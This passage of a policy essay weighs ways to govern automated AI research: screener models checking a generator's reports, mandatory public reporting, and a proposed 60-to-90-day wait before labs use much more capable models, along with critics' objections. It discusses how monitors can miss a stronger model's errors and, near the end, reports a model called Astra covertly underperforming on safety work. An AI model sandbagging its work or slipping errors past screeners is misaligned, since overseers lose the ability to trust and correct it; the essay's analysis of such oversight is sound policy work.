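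A research loop could keep using an older generator. This might make oversight easier for a while, since a weaker generator's mistakes are usually easier for a screener to spot. But the lab would still have just as many reports to read.

### Public reporting

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Kahn, Pachocki goes further and wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research.

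Reporting is a much smaller burden than monitoring or a pause, but its value depends on what companies have to disclose. Outsiders would learn little about oversight from the number of agents or hours of agent work. For a screened loop, they would need to know how many attempts the lab made, what share the screener passed, how well it handled planted reports, and what people found when they checked a sample of the rejects. Disclosing most of these figures would reveal little about a lab's research methods, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold them than it was for the technical details in METR's report on Anthropic.

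thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He argues that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. Independent audits would help only if the auditors could demand changes. Placing outside evaluators inside the labs is another option, but thezvi thinks that labs have not fully given them the access of an employee, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

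### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal rules on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, the pace of frontier development and the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rule on recursive self-improvement would slow the loop by making a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

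Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its new frontier models in capabilities research. If a lab produced such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research 8% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise this to 33%, and a 90-day wait to 49%. Research would continue with the previous model during the wait, so the lab would lose only the newest model's advantage over it.

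The delay would give a lab running a screened loop time to test the old screener on the new model's work before relying on it. This matters because a stronger generator can produce errors that the old screener misses. Fourteen days might be enough for planted reports and a few hundred human checks, but finding unfamiliar kinds of error could take much longer. The law would also have to define "much more capable", or a lab could avoid the wait by releasing smaller upgrades more often.

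Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the plan would protect the leading labs. He argues that they can afford the lawyers to shape the rules and keep newcomers out, and that Amodei does not explain how to make the regulators trustworthy.

The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so small competitors would not bear its costs at first. But a company that caught up would then face rules that the older labs had helped write. The objection is a good reason to keep the labs from controlling the details, but it does not show that a waiting period would be useless.

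Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is not that long, so he wants a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

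The exemption for safety work would let researchers use the strongest model on safety problems early, which could help safety research keep up. But Astra covertly underperformed in this work, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to miss the most important errors in it. Before relying on a new model's safety research, a lab would need to compare its work with that of an older model on matched tasks, as OpenAI did.
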